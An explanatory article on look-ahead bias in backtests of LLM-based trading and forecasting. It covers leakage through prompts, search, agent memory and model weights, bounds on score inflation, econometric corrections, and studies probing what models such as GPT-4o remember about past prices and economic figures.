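# Look-ahead bias and hidden memory effects in decisions made by large language models

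## What look-ahead bias means when a language model makes the decision

Look-ahead bias is the distortion of a test result by information that did not exist, or that nobody could obtain, at the time of the decision being tested. The term comes from quantitative finance, where analysts have long tested trading rules on past prices. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, now help make such decisions. They read news and company filings and answer "buy", "sell" or "hold", or they estimate the probability of some event. Researchers usually test them on past events because the outcomes are known. But if a model's training text extends past the date of the decision, it may describe what happened next, and a good test score may come from memory of the outcome, which the model cannot have when it is used on future events.

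A backtest replays past decisions and scores them against outcomes that the tester already knows. A live test records each decision before its outcome exists. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call live testing the gold standard, but it can take months or years, which is too slow for comparing this month's models. So most of the published evidence comes from backtests.

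Two dates matter in any backtest of an LLM. The as-of date is the date on which the replayed decision nominally takes place, and after which the system may use no information. The training cutoff is the end of the text from which the model learned. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, study the case where the cutoff is the later of the two. One of their examples is the question whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. If the answer came out before the cutoff, the model may simply reproduce it; if it came out afterwards, the model has to reason. (Developers give a stated cutoff for most models. The effective cutoff, after which a model's measured knowledge of events falls away, may differ from it.)

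Nothing later than the as-of date may affect the decision in a backtest. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) describes a backtest as a claim about what a system would have decided had it been running on that date. In live use, later events have not happened yet, so no system could make a decision that depends on them. Fonseca turns this requirement into an exact condition borrowed from computer security. If two histories agree on everything available up to the as-of date, the system must reach the same decision in both, however they differ afterwards. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule's older financial name, non-anticipativity, and reports that only 26.8% of 164 conference papers on LLMs in finance from 2023 to 2025 acknowledge look-ahead bias.

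### A decision on 30 June 2023

Suppose a tester in 2026 wants to know how well an LLM system picks shares. The as-of date is Friday 30 June 2023, before the market opens, and the system must decide whether to buy one company's shares and hold them until the end of September. The system consists of a prompt, a news search, a table of prices and economic figures, an agent memory store, and a model trained on text up to 2025. Real trading agents have a similar structure, which *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes in terms of perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Information from after the as-of date, called leakage, can enter through any of the five parts.

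Even the prompt can contain information from after June 2023. The tester chose the company in 2026, probably from among firms that still exist, so the choice itself reflects later events. The wording of a question can also reveal what happened later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", since she would not have reached that age until 2026. The prompt may also include text that the tester didn't write. Many products place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's words. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

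Deleting the table rows dated after 30 June is not enough, because a row's date usually gives the period the figure describes, and the figure may have come out much later. Fonseca distinguishes these two times as reference time and availability. The closing price of 30 June refers to 30 June, but a system that decides before the market opens that day cannot have it. The same problem arises with US economic growth. On 29 June 2023, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the national accounts, raised its estimate of first-quarter growth to an annual rate of 2.0%, from 1.3% a month earlier (*Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised Estimate)*, 2023). The system may use the 2.0%, because it was published one day before the as-of date. The second quarter ended on the as-of date, but BEA had scheduled its first estimate for that quarter for 27 July. A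 filter that keeps every quarter ending on or before 30 June would include that estimate almost four weeks early.

The tester sets the news search's date limit to 30 June 2023. Paleka and colleagues list several reasons why such limits fail. Publishers edit pages without changing the date at the top. Sidebars and comments show current material next to an old article. Sometimes the search engine has no reliable record of when a page first appeared. Even when every page is old, the engine ranks them with present-day software, so articles that turned out to matter may come first. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gives prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. Xia and colleagues point out a smaller problem, which is that a news timestamp often records when an item was published, before a trading system would have received it. Fu (2025), in *The New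 Quant*, recommends that testers allow only documents that were available at the time of the decision.

An agent memory store holds the notes, summaries, past trades or cached answers that the software keeps and feeds back to the model. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes one common kind, episodic memory, as persistent storage of an agent's experiences across sessions. This persistence is useful in live use, but in a replay it can expose the model to later information. If the tester has already run the system through the autumn of 2023 and then sets the clock back to June without emptying the store, the autumn's notes are still there. Even a single run in date order can have this problem. Suppose the system buys an asset on 12 June to hold for thirty days, and the software, which already has the full price table, immediately stores the result with the trade. A search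 of the store on 30 June then returns a profit or loss that nobody could know before 12 July. Xia and colleagues call this the "Oracle Fallacy" and propose an outcome embargo, which labels each stored result with the time it becomes observable and hides it until the simulated clock reaches that time.

Even if the tester fixed everything described so far, the model would remain a source of look-ahead bias, because its training text covers the whole holding period and a year or more of commentary on it.

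Later information can reach the model by three routes: the prompt and data, retrieval and stored notes, and parametric memory. Parametric memory is knowledge stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A person can in principle read prompts, tables, search results and notes, but can't read the weights in the same way. In practice, a provider may keep its system prompt secret, and a live search may return something else tomorrow.

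### How an outcome gets into the weights

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call the resulting fault parametric look-ahead bias and note that audits of the data pipeline cannot detect it.

An LLM learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. At each point in an enormous quantity of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) illustrates the effect with a piece of financial news. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up by roughly 318%. The training text of later models probably included the original announcement, coverage of the surge, and later articles that covered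 both the loan and the surge. To predict those later articles well, a model must associate the loan with the jump. When it is then given only the loan headline, a favourable verdict is already the likely continuation, whether or not any analysis of the loan would support it. Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Kodak is an extreme case, and few share movements get that much coverage, but the mechanism does not depend on the size of the jump.

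Look-ahead bias can occur even if neither the test question nor the exact outcome appears in the training text. Zhang and Stadie describe the link as a common cause: events after the as-of date settle the outcome and also generate the articles, posts and reports that go into training. In the June example, strong results in August might raise the share price and also be widely covered in the business press. A model trained on that coverage has evidence about September's price even if no sentence states it. Searching the training text for a copy of the test question would therefore not detect the bias.

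An audit of data compares the date on each item with the as-of date, but a model's weights contain neither items nor dates. Each training passage shifts a great many weights slightly, and no particular weight stands for an article from August 2023. Fonseca's condition of two histories is also hard to test on weights. With a price table, a tester can alter the rows after 30 June, run the system again and see whether the decision changes. The same check on the weights would require retraining the model on newspapers from an alternative history in which the share went the other way. Nor can a tester simply forbid the model to use its memory, because most of that memory is legitimate. The same weights hold its knowledge of what a share is, what the company was doing before June 2023, and whatever it absorbed about the autumn.

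Later knowledge can be more or less specific, and it can make a model's decisions worse. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, an early study of the problem in LLMs, Glasserman and Lin (2023) imagine a model judging the neutral headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". A model that remembers the poor earnings that followed calls the news bad and profits from it. A model that remembers only that Google did well in 2019 calls the news good and loses money. Glasserman and Lin use "look-ahead bias" only for specific knowledge of what came next. They call the interference from general knowledge a distraction effect, which may also come from facts older than the headline. Kong and colleagues define look-ahead bias more broadly, to cover any information that was unavailable at decision time. Under their definition, the memory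 of Google's good year also counts to the extent that it rests on events after the headline, even though it hurts the model's performance.

### What is old and what language models add

Much of this problem would be familiar to an analyst who had never used an LLM, and revised figures are a classic source of it. Paleka and colleagues note that the energy company Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer carry the original numbers, which investors acted on. Official statistics are also revised. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) changed growth in the second quarter of 2022 from -0.6% to 0.3%, so a system that replays June 2023 with the updated table uses an expansion where the earlier table had a contraction. FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, returns the figures as known today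 unless the user asks for another date, while its sister service ALFRED keeps the earlier versions. FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* reports that the first release for September 2017 had US employment falling by 33,000, and later releases had it rising by as many as 38,000.

Using lists of surviving firms is another old fault. If the tester draws the candidates for June 2023 from a current share index, companies that have since gone bankrupt are missing, and almost any buying strategy looks safer than it was. Features computed over the whole sample are a less visible fault. Analysts often rescale prices by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. If the average covers 2015 to 2025, a price on 30 June 2023 can come out as "low" because the share rose afterwards, even though no row in the table is dated after that day.

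All of these faults are in the data, and better data fixes them. With older prediction models, an analyst could also solve the training problem by refitting the model for each past date on earlier data only. Glasserman and Lin considered that computationally infeasible for LLMs in 2023. Several groups have since trained models on text that stops at a fixed date, but most studies use models off the shelf. Li and colleagues point out that a long backtest overlaps with the training text, while the period after the training cutoff is too short for reliable statistics. New models make this worse because their later cutoffs mean the training text may contain answers to some test questions that were clean for earlier models.

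### Two scores

Most results in this field are reported as one of two numbers. One is the Sharpe ratio, used for trading strategies, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe deposit would have paid) divided by the variability of returns. If a strategy's annual returns relative to the risk-free rate are 12, −8, 6 and 10 percentage points over four years, the average is 5, the standard deviation is about 9.0, and the ratio is 0.55. If the model's memory of the bad year keeps the strategy in cash throughout that year, the −8 becomes 0. The average then rises to 7, the standard deviation falls to about 5.3, and the ratio is 1.32. The ratio more than doubles because avoiding the loss both raises the average and reduces the variability.

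The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast of an event as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, (P − Y)², where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. If the system gives a probability of 0.6 that the share price will be higher at the end of September 2023, and it is, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If some memory of later text raises the forecast to 0.9, the score is 0.01. The difference of 0.15 is inflation, the part of a backtest score that is due to leakage. The tester can't calculate this difference from the backtest, which records only the 0.9 and not the 0.6 that a model without the later text would have given.

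## Mathematical results on how leakage inflates a score

Zhang and Stadie base their mathematical account of backtests on the forecast that the model would have given without the later text, which is the number missing from the June 2023 example. They treat a backtest score as a mixture of skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the tester wants to measure. Recency is a legitimate advantage on questions close to the cutoff, because training text covers recent periods more densely and the model's knowledge becomes outdated after the cutoff. In a model without search tools, leakage is information about outcomes held in the weights. Recency and leakage are hard to separate because both depend on the cutoff. A question settled a month before the cutoff concerns a period the model legitimately knows well, but its answer is also likely to be in the training text.

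As in the Brier score, Y is the outcome of a question and P the model's forecast. Let G be the time from the cutoff to the day the question resolves, meaning the day its outcome becomes known. G is negative when the question resolved before the cutoff, which is when leakage is possible. A further variable, X, records how hard the question was; a crowd forecast made at the time will do, since it does not depend on the model. The observed loss m is the model's average Brier score at a given X and G. The honest loss m₀ is the average that the same model would have scored with legitimate information only. Inflation is the average difference between them on questions that resolved before the cutoff:

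B = E[m₀ − m | G < 0]

If the model's loss on those questions is 0.15 and would have been 0.19 without leakage, B is 0.04, but the tester sees only the 0.15.

Zhang and Stadie call text written between the as-of date and the cutoff "bridge data". This text shares a common cause with the outcome, so it carries evidence about the outcome. If the model were trained twice, once with the bridge data and once without, the difference between the two Brier scores would be the inflation, provided that the loss of the model trained without bridge data equals the honest loss.

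If these imaginary twins are ideal learners, which make perfect use of their text, inflation equals the variance of the forecast revisions that the bridge data cause. Suppose the clean forecast is 0.5 and the bridge data move it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The variance, and so the inflation, is 0.16. In a quiet period the bridge data might move the forecast only to 0.55 or 0.45, and the inflation would be 0.0025. Real models are not ideal learners, and extra training also changes their forecasts in ways unrelated to the outcome. Zhang and Stadie prove that such changes, if they have no systematic direction, can only worsen the average score.

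Nobody can build the clean twin of a commercial model, though. Text cannot simply be removed from trained weights, and a retrained substitute would need a cutoff earlier than every test question, making it too outdated to stand in for the original. Testers can therefore only compare one model with itself at different dates, and the effect of recency does not cancel out in that comparison.

### What forecasts and outcomes leave open

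Zhang and Stadie's main theorem assumes only that leakage never raises the average loss and has no effect on questions that resolve after the cutoff. Recency may affect the loss in any way. The same forecasts and outcomes are then consistent with any inflation B from 0 to E[1 − m | G < 0]. If the observed loss is 0.15, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85.

In the proof, there is no leakage after the cutoff, so the observed loss is the honest loss. Before the cutoff, the data give only m, the honest loss minus the leakage. For any t from 0 to 1, the honest loss could be m + t(1 − m) and the leakage t(1 − m), because their difference is always m. A clean backtest (t = 0) and the worst possible one (t = 1) therefore produce exactly the same record.

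This is why more data does not help. A hundred times as many questions would narrow an estimate of 0.15 ± 0.02 to 0.150 ± 0.002, but would not show how much of it comes from leakage.

The top of the range is unrealistic, since a loss of 1 without leakage would require the model to be certain and wrong on every question. A tester might reasonably assume that, without leakage, the model would do no worse than answering 0.5 every time, which gives a loss of 0.25. With an observed loss of 0.15, the inflation would then be between 0 and 0.10. But this assumption comes from outside the data, and the range still includes zero.

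The usual check for contamination compares losses before and after the cutoff and treats a worse score afterwards as a sign of leakage. Four invented models show what is wrong with it:

| Model | Honest loss before cutoff | Inflation | Observed loss before | Observed loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

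The tester sees only the last two columns. Models A and B both score the same before and after the cutoff, but B would have done worse on the older questions without its memory of the outcomes. Models C and D get worse by the same amount after the cutoff, and in C the decline is entirely due to recency. C's pattern is common in practice. Zhang and Stadie found a significant decline over time in four of five commercial models, on questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs.

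### A stricter argument about single answers

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, study individual answers rather than the average loss that Zhang and Stadie study. Their target is the answer the model would have given if its developer had run the same training procedure only on information available at the as-of date. The tester sees the fully trained model's answer, perhaps to a prompt with an added instruction such as "use only data before 2010". The paper proves that this observed answer is compatible with every possible value of the target.

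Suppose the permitted answers are "up", "down" and "flat", and the model answers "up". The restricted model might also have answered "up", or it might have answered "down", and the tester would observe the same thing in both cases. A correct forecast may therefore come from skill or from recall. A wrong one is no easier to interpret, because the model may have made a genuine mistake or may have imitated what forecasters believed at the time. Asking again with different prompts does not help, because the tester still cannot tell how the restricted model would have answered each one. Further training meant to make the model forget does not help either, because it may have removed the information or taught the model to withhold it, and the outputs look the same either way.

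The proof requires only that some setting of the weights would produce each possible answer. It shows how little a tester can establish from outputs without assuming anything about how the restricted model relates to the full one. Because it uses no facts about what the model has memorised, it is not evidence that a particular backtest is contaminated. A tester who can defend such an assumption, for instance that an older model from the same family behaves similarly, can learn more from the outputs. Gao and colleagues encounter a related problem when they model a forecast as a true expectation plus a memory term, because a plain regression of outcomes on forecasts cannot separate the two.

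Look-ahead bias does not affect every task. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if training on later text would not change the answer. Copying a reported figure out of a filing is usually future-invariant, and so is counting words. Judging sentiment is not, because a model trained only on earlier text might call a 2007 article about housing optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might call it negative. Extracting the "risks" mentioned in an earnings call is not simple copying either, since which remarks count as risks depends partly on which of them later came true. A practical test is whether an analyst would change their answer if they knew what happened next.

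Researchers often report a long backtest as their main result and check for memory effects with a few questions from after the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that similar accuracy in the two periods cannot rule out memory effects when the later sample is small. When the earlier sample is much larger, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy after the cutoff and n is the number of questions there. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, that is about 0.07. If memory had added ten percentage points to the earlier accuracy, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it only about 42% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 150 later questions. A tester with enough later questions to settle the matter should report the accuracy on those questions as the main result.

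### The convex-pull law

The theorem leaves open how a leaked outcome changes a forecast. Zhang and Stadie propose a simple model, in which leaked information pulls the honest forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × Y

At w = 0 the leak has no effect, and at w = 1 the model outputs the outcome itself. Values in between describe a model that has absorbed evidence about the outcome but has not memorised it.

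The pull shrinks the distance between forecast and outcome to (1 − w) times what it was. The Brier score squares this distance, so it falls from b₀, its value without leakage, to (1 − w)²b₀. The reduction is b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = w(2 − w)b₀.

If an honest forecast for an event that happened is 0.4, w = 0.5 moves it to 0.7 and cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.09. Complete knowledge of the outcome would have cut the loss by the full 0.36, so half the leaked signal gives 75% of the full inflation. By the same formula, w = 0.3 already gives 51%. Squaring penalises large errors heavily, so the first half of the move towards the outcome removes most of the loss. In the June 2023 example, the move from 0.6 to 0.9 corresponds to w = 0.75 and reduced the loss by 0.15 out of a possible 0.16.

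The factor b₀ matters just as much. If the forecast without leakage was already 0.9 and the event happened, b₀ is 0.01 and a pull of w = 0.5 reduces it by only 0.0075. If that forecast was 0.1, b₀ is 0.81 and the same pull reduces it by 0.61. Leakage therefore inflates a score most on questions where the training text covered the outcome well and the model would otherwise have given that outcome a low probability. The share of contaminated questions is a poor guide to inflation, since two backtests with the same share can be inflated by very different amounts.

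The law excludes memories that mislead, such as the memory of Google's good year in the previous section. Suppose such a memory raises a forecast from 0.4 to 0.5 and the event does not happen. The leak then worsens the score by raising the loss from 0.16 to 0.25, which corresponds to a w of −0.25. The algebra still works for a negative w, but leakage is no longer guaranteed to improve the model's score.

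A single question also cannot refute the law, because any forecast between the honest forecast and the outcome fits it for some w. The law can be tested when one value of w has to fit many questions, or when w is measured separately. In an experiment with outcomes deliberately planted in training text, Zhang and Stadie found that a common w fitted seven of ten groups of questions, and that the largest error was an overstatement on the hardest ones.

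Scores that don't use squared error do not give the same bonus for partial recall. For programming tasks, Zhang and Stadie suppose that a model reproduces a memorised solution with probability w and otherwise attempts the problem without recall. If it would solve 40% of problems without recall and w is 0.5, its success rate rises to 70%, a gain of 30 percentage points out of a possible 60. The theorem about the range of B, however, holds for any loss with a fixed maximum. The Sharpe ratio is not an average of such losses, so neither result applies to it directly.

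### Two references from outside the backtest

The range for B is wide because the backtest does not determine the honest loss before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie describe two standard methods in economics for determining it with outside information.

Regression discontinuity estimates leakage at the cutoff. Economists use the method where a rule has a sharp threshold, such as an exam mark that decides admission, and compare people just above it with people just below. Here the tester compares questions that resolved just before the cutoff with questions that resolved just after. The central assumption is that the honest loss changes smoothly with time, so recency cannot cause a sudden jump, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If the loss approaches 0.15 from the earlier side and 0.20 from the later side, the jump of 0.05 is the leakage at the cutoff. The tester also needs enough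 comparable questions close to the cutoff on both sides.

That jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate B over the whole backtest, the tester has to fit a curve to the honest loss after the cutoff and extend it backwards, which works only if the curve has the right form. On one set of programming problems, Zhang and Stadie's correction for a single model ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve and period they chose, so they reported only the jump.

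Several things can distort the jump even when the dates are right. Text about events in the final week before the training set closes may not reach it in time, so memory fades gradually as the cutoff approaches. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff are practically settled before it, such as an election with decisive polls, and the model can answer them legitimately. Both effects shrink the jump, so a small jump does not rule out heavy leakage on earlier questions. Leaked text can also alter forecasts on questions whose answers were not in the training data. If most leaked outcomes are "no", for example, the model may lean towards "no" on all questions. This spillover can enlarge or shrink the jump, and in the planted-leakage experiment the jump was about twice the average inflation per question.

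If the true cutoff is later than the tester believes, leakage can occur on both sides of the assumed boundary, and leakage spread evenly over the period produces no jump there. Testers can move the boundary by a month or two to see whether the result holds, and can run the same comparison at dates where no jump should occur.

Difference-in-differences compares the target model with a clean model, one that cannot have seen the outcomes in the test period. The tester measures how much each model's loss changes from before the target's cutoff to after it, then subtracts the clean model's change from the target's. The questions are weighted so that the mix is the same throughout. For example, if the target's loss rises from 0.14 to 0.20 and the clean model's from 0.21 to 0.25, the changes are 0.06 and 0.04. B, the estimated effect of leakage, is then 0.02, and the target's adjusted loss before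 the cutoff is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. The clean model may be worse overall, because a constant difference in ability cancels in the subtraction.

The comparison assumes that, without leakage, the two models' losses would change by the same amount over time. This is a demanding condition because a clean model needs an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge is older throughout the test period. If the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its loss changes little, and the subtraction counts the target's benefit from that knowledge as leakage. A clean model whose loss changes more than the target's would without leakage causes the opposite error, hiding real leakage. Testers can compare the two models' trends on later questions that are clean for both, but they cannot check the earlier period directly because leakage may have affected the target's scores there.

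A tester who wants to measure only the leakage at the target model's cutoff can use a second model that has leakage of its own. That leakage must change smoothly across the cutoff, and anything else that causes a jump there, such as a change in the questions, must affect both models equally.

Both methods measure net leakage, so they do not need the convex-pull law, which excludes misleading memories. However, helpful and misleading memories can cancel and leave an estimate near zero.

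### Samples that need no correction

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, ask when the choice of test documents yields a score that needs no correction. In their econometric framework, a researcher collects texts, has an LLM predict an outcome linked to each, and averages the losses. The researcher wants to know the model's loss over a wider population of texts, but does not know which of those texts the model trained on.

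Ludwig and his co-authors prove that the sample average reflects performance in the population if and only if one bias term is zero. For each text, the probability of its actual training status (in the training data or not) given that the researcher sampled it is divided by the same probability without that condition. The term multiplies this ratio, minus one, by the loss on that text. In an invented example, the model trained on 20% of a population of headlines but on 80% of those in the researcher's sample, because the researcher and the developer used the same public archive. If the average loss is 0.10 on headlines the model trained on and 0.20 on the rest, the population average is 0.18, but the sample average is 0.12. Ludwig and his co-authors compare this to omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when an unmeasured factor affects both who is in a sample and their outcomes.

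Their check suggests that such overlap occurs with economic texts. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and it completed 344 exactly. It did the same for 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019. They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill passed the House 91.2% of the time, but this is weak evidence of memory. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always answering "no" would have been right 92.6% of the time.

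Ludwig and colleagues describe several designs that make the bias term zero. One is to use a model whose weights were published on a known date and test it only on documents that appeared later. Closed commercial models do not allow this in the same way, because their developers may keep changing them. Another is to use confidential documents that never entered any public collection. A researcher can also take a random sample from a complete collection, such as all economics papers from 2000 to 2020, because random sampling is unrelated to the developer's choice of training text. The researcher can also study the entire collection and draw conclusions only about that collection.

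Random sampling can estimate how well a model performs on a collection, but it does not remove look-ahead bias. If the model has memorised the citation counts of every paper in the collection, a random sample will correctly estimate its excellent performance there. That result would be a poor guide to how the model would do on papers published next year, or to what it could have predicted in 2010. Testing on confidential documents has a related weakness because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue, later information in the weights can affect a decision even when the input text is new to the model. For example, a private memo about a listed company may be absent from the training text while the company's later share price appears throughout it. In a trading or forecasting test, both the documents and the outcomes have to come after the publication of the weights.

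## Asking models what they remember about past outcomes

A tester who cannot wait for new outcomes can at least check whether the model remembers old ones. The most direct check is a recall probe, in which the tester gives the model only a name and a date and asks what happened. The prompt contains nothing to reason from, so consistently precise and correct answers almost certainly come from the model's weights.

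### Index levels, economic figures and headlines

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for each of 8,488 trading days between January 1990 and September 2023. They used an August 2024 version of the model, whose training data ended in October 2023. Its answers were off by 0.61% on average and gave the right direction of change from the previous day 80.6% of the time. For days after the training cutoff, the average error was 16.87% and the direction was right 45.7% of the time, no better than chance. The model is now old, and its error rates may not carry over to current models.

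GPT-4o came even closer on economic statistics. Before the cutoff, its monthly unemployment figures differed from the published ones by 0.03 percentage points on average, its inflation figures by 0.04 and its figures for growth in gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.15. After the cutoff, these errors grew to 0.26, 0.38 and 0.95. The later period contained only 17 months and six quarters, but the evidence for memory comes mainly from the earlier period, because a model with no data in the prompt cannot work out 405 monthly unemployment rates to within a few hundredths of a point.

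Lopez-Lira and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, showing GPT-4o undated front-page headlines from a single day's *Wall Street Journal*, about nine at a time, and asking when they had appeared. The model named the right month and year for 90.4% of the days before its cutoff and the exact day for 47.0%. For later days, the figures were 20.7% and 7.9%. Leaving the date out of a prompt therefore does little to stop a model from working out when the text was written.

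Some of their other results are weaker evidence than they look. In one version, the prompt also gave the index's two previous closing levels, and the error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, about what the model had achieved from memory on earlier dates. An index seldom moves far in a day, so repeating the previous close gives a small error. The direction of change is a better test here, and the model got it right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff and 54.4% after it. For a broad sample of individual shares, with the two previous month-end prices in the prompt, even direction cannot separate memory from what the model inferred from the prices. GPT-4o got it right 74–76% of the time before the cutoff and 72–76% after it.

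The same problem affects an argument that Lopez-Lira and colleagues make. The model's error on Apple's share price fell from 36.4% to 5.9% when they supplied the previous prices, and they take this as a sign that a bare question retrieves only part of what the model remembers. But the same kind of prompt gave an error of 4.1% after the cutoff, where there was nothing to remember. Their general point still holds. Although a correct answer shows that a memory exists, a wrong answer or a refusal does not rule one out, because another wording may retrieve what the first one missed.

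### First releases mixed with revisions

In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested another older model, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked for quarterly figures going back to the 1940s, repeating each question ten times and averaging the answers. For the 2010s, the typical error (the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight) was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation. It was much larger for GDP growth (1.07) and industrial production growth (2.60). The model followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

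These GDP errors are far larger than GPT-4o's. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model or the prompt explains the difference. The choice of series may matter too. Crane and colleagues used annualized quarterly growth, while Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the GDP series in one of their tests as year-over-year growth, which varies much less.

The more important finding for backtests is that the model mixed different versions of the same number. Crane and colleagues asked it for GDP growth as first published and, separately, for the figure after all revisions. They then calculated which weighted average of the two published figures best matched the model's answers for 1980 to 2019. The first release had a weight of 41% when they asked for the revised figure, and the revised figure had a weight of 34% when they asked for the first release. With these weights, if the first release was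 1.0% and the revised figure is 3.0%, the model would give about 1.7% for the first release and 2.2% for the revised figure, neither of which was published. A backtest of that quarter would then start from a figure that includes part of a later revision, even if the tester's own tables contain only first releases.

Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model's figure for a given quarter reflected growth in the next one. They told the model to use no data from after the quarter in question, then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, meaning actual GDP growth minus the median professional forecast. A simple comparison showed no relation. After controlling for expected, current and past growth, a surprise of one percentage point was associated with a shift in the model's figure for the previous quarter of 0.27 points in data from 1960 to 1989, and 0.16 points in data from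 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020. The relation disappeared when all years were pooled, including 2020, and Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

A model playing an analyst on a past date also has to identify which figures had been published by then. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked a model which month's data was the latest available for 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure had not yet come out. No single indicator failed on more than 7% of days, but the failures fell on different days. In early January 2015, for instance, the model treated December's employment report as published because the report usually appears in the first week of the month, but that one came out on the 9th. The model also made the opposite mistake of citing old figures when newer ones were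 available. When prompted to be less cautious, it made this mistake less often for consumer prices but cited unpublished figures more often.

### Which outcomes models remember best

Models remember some outcomes better than others, and the amount of text about an outcome seems to explain much of the difference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sorted US shares into five groups by company size and asked for month-end prices without providing any other information. For 2014 to 2023, GPT-4o's average error was 3.2% for the largest companies and 15.2% for the smallest. It got the direction of the monthly change right 79.5% of the time for the largest companies and 48.6% for the smallest. Over the period since 1990, it declined to give a price for about a third of the questions on the smallest group.

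Models recall recent periods more accurately than distant ones. GPT-4o's figures for the monthly change in US jobs were off by 66% on average over the full period but exact for the last nine years before the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical error on GDP growth was 3.5 points for the 1970s and about a third of that for the 2010s. Crane and colleagues warn against attributing all of this to the amount of text. The economy was more volatile in the earlier decades, and a model that gives a smoothed version of history will make larger errors when the real figures vary more.

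This fading can affect well-known companies too. GPT-4o's average price error was 0.4% for Meta, listed since 2012, but 36.4% for Apple since 1990. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point to the length of Apple's price history. Share splits may be another cause, because old prices circulate both as originally quoted and as adjusted for later splits. Nearly all of the Apple error came from figures that were too low, which is what split-adjusted prices would produce.

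A backtest on large US companies over the past decade tests a model on the outcomes it is most likely to have memorized. Switching to small companies reduces the problem but does not guarantee a clean sample, because a model may have memorized an outcome even if it fails to recall it when asked.

### Whether models can report what they know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether testers could ask a model which outcomes it knows and drop those from the backtest. It used a benchmark called FinDendro, which contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices of large companies and 333 monthly outcomes of Federal Reserve interest-rate policy. The economic figures are first releases, so a later revision does not count as correct.

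Each fact produces four multiple-choice prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.

- The value prompt asks only what inflation was.
- The recall prompt asks the model to retrieve the figure from memory. Every option now appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows the value and once with a statement that it is guessing.
- The predict prompt asks for a prediction, and again pairs every option with a statement that the model does or does not already know the outcome.
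- The dated prompt is the predict prompt with an added instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as on that date.

Many monthly figures barely change, so a model could score well by repeating last month's value. Qian and colleagues found that doing this picks the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, and they left those facts out of the knowledge score. Interest-rate decisions have a similar problem, because "unchanged" is right in 78% of months. For these decisions, they averaged the accuracy for rises, cuts and no change, so that always answering "unchanged" scores one third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which random guessing would score about 27%.

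GPT-5, released in 2025, answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but chose a "know" option for only 38% of all 2,226 facts. The paper's figures imply that it chose a "know" option for about 45% of the controlled facts, which is still far below 76%.

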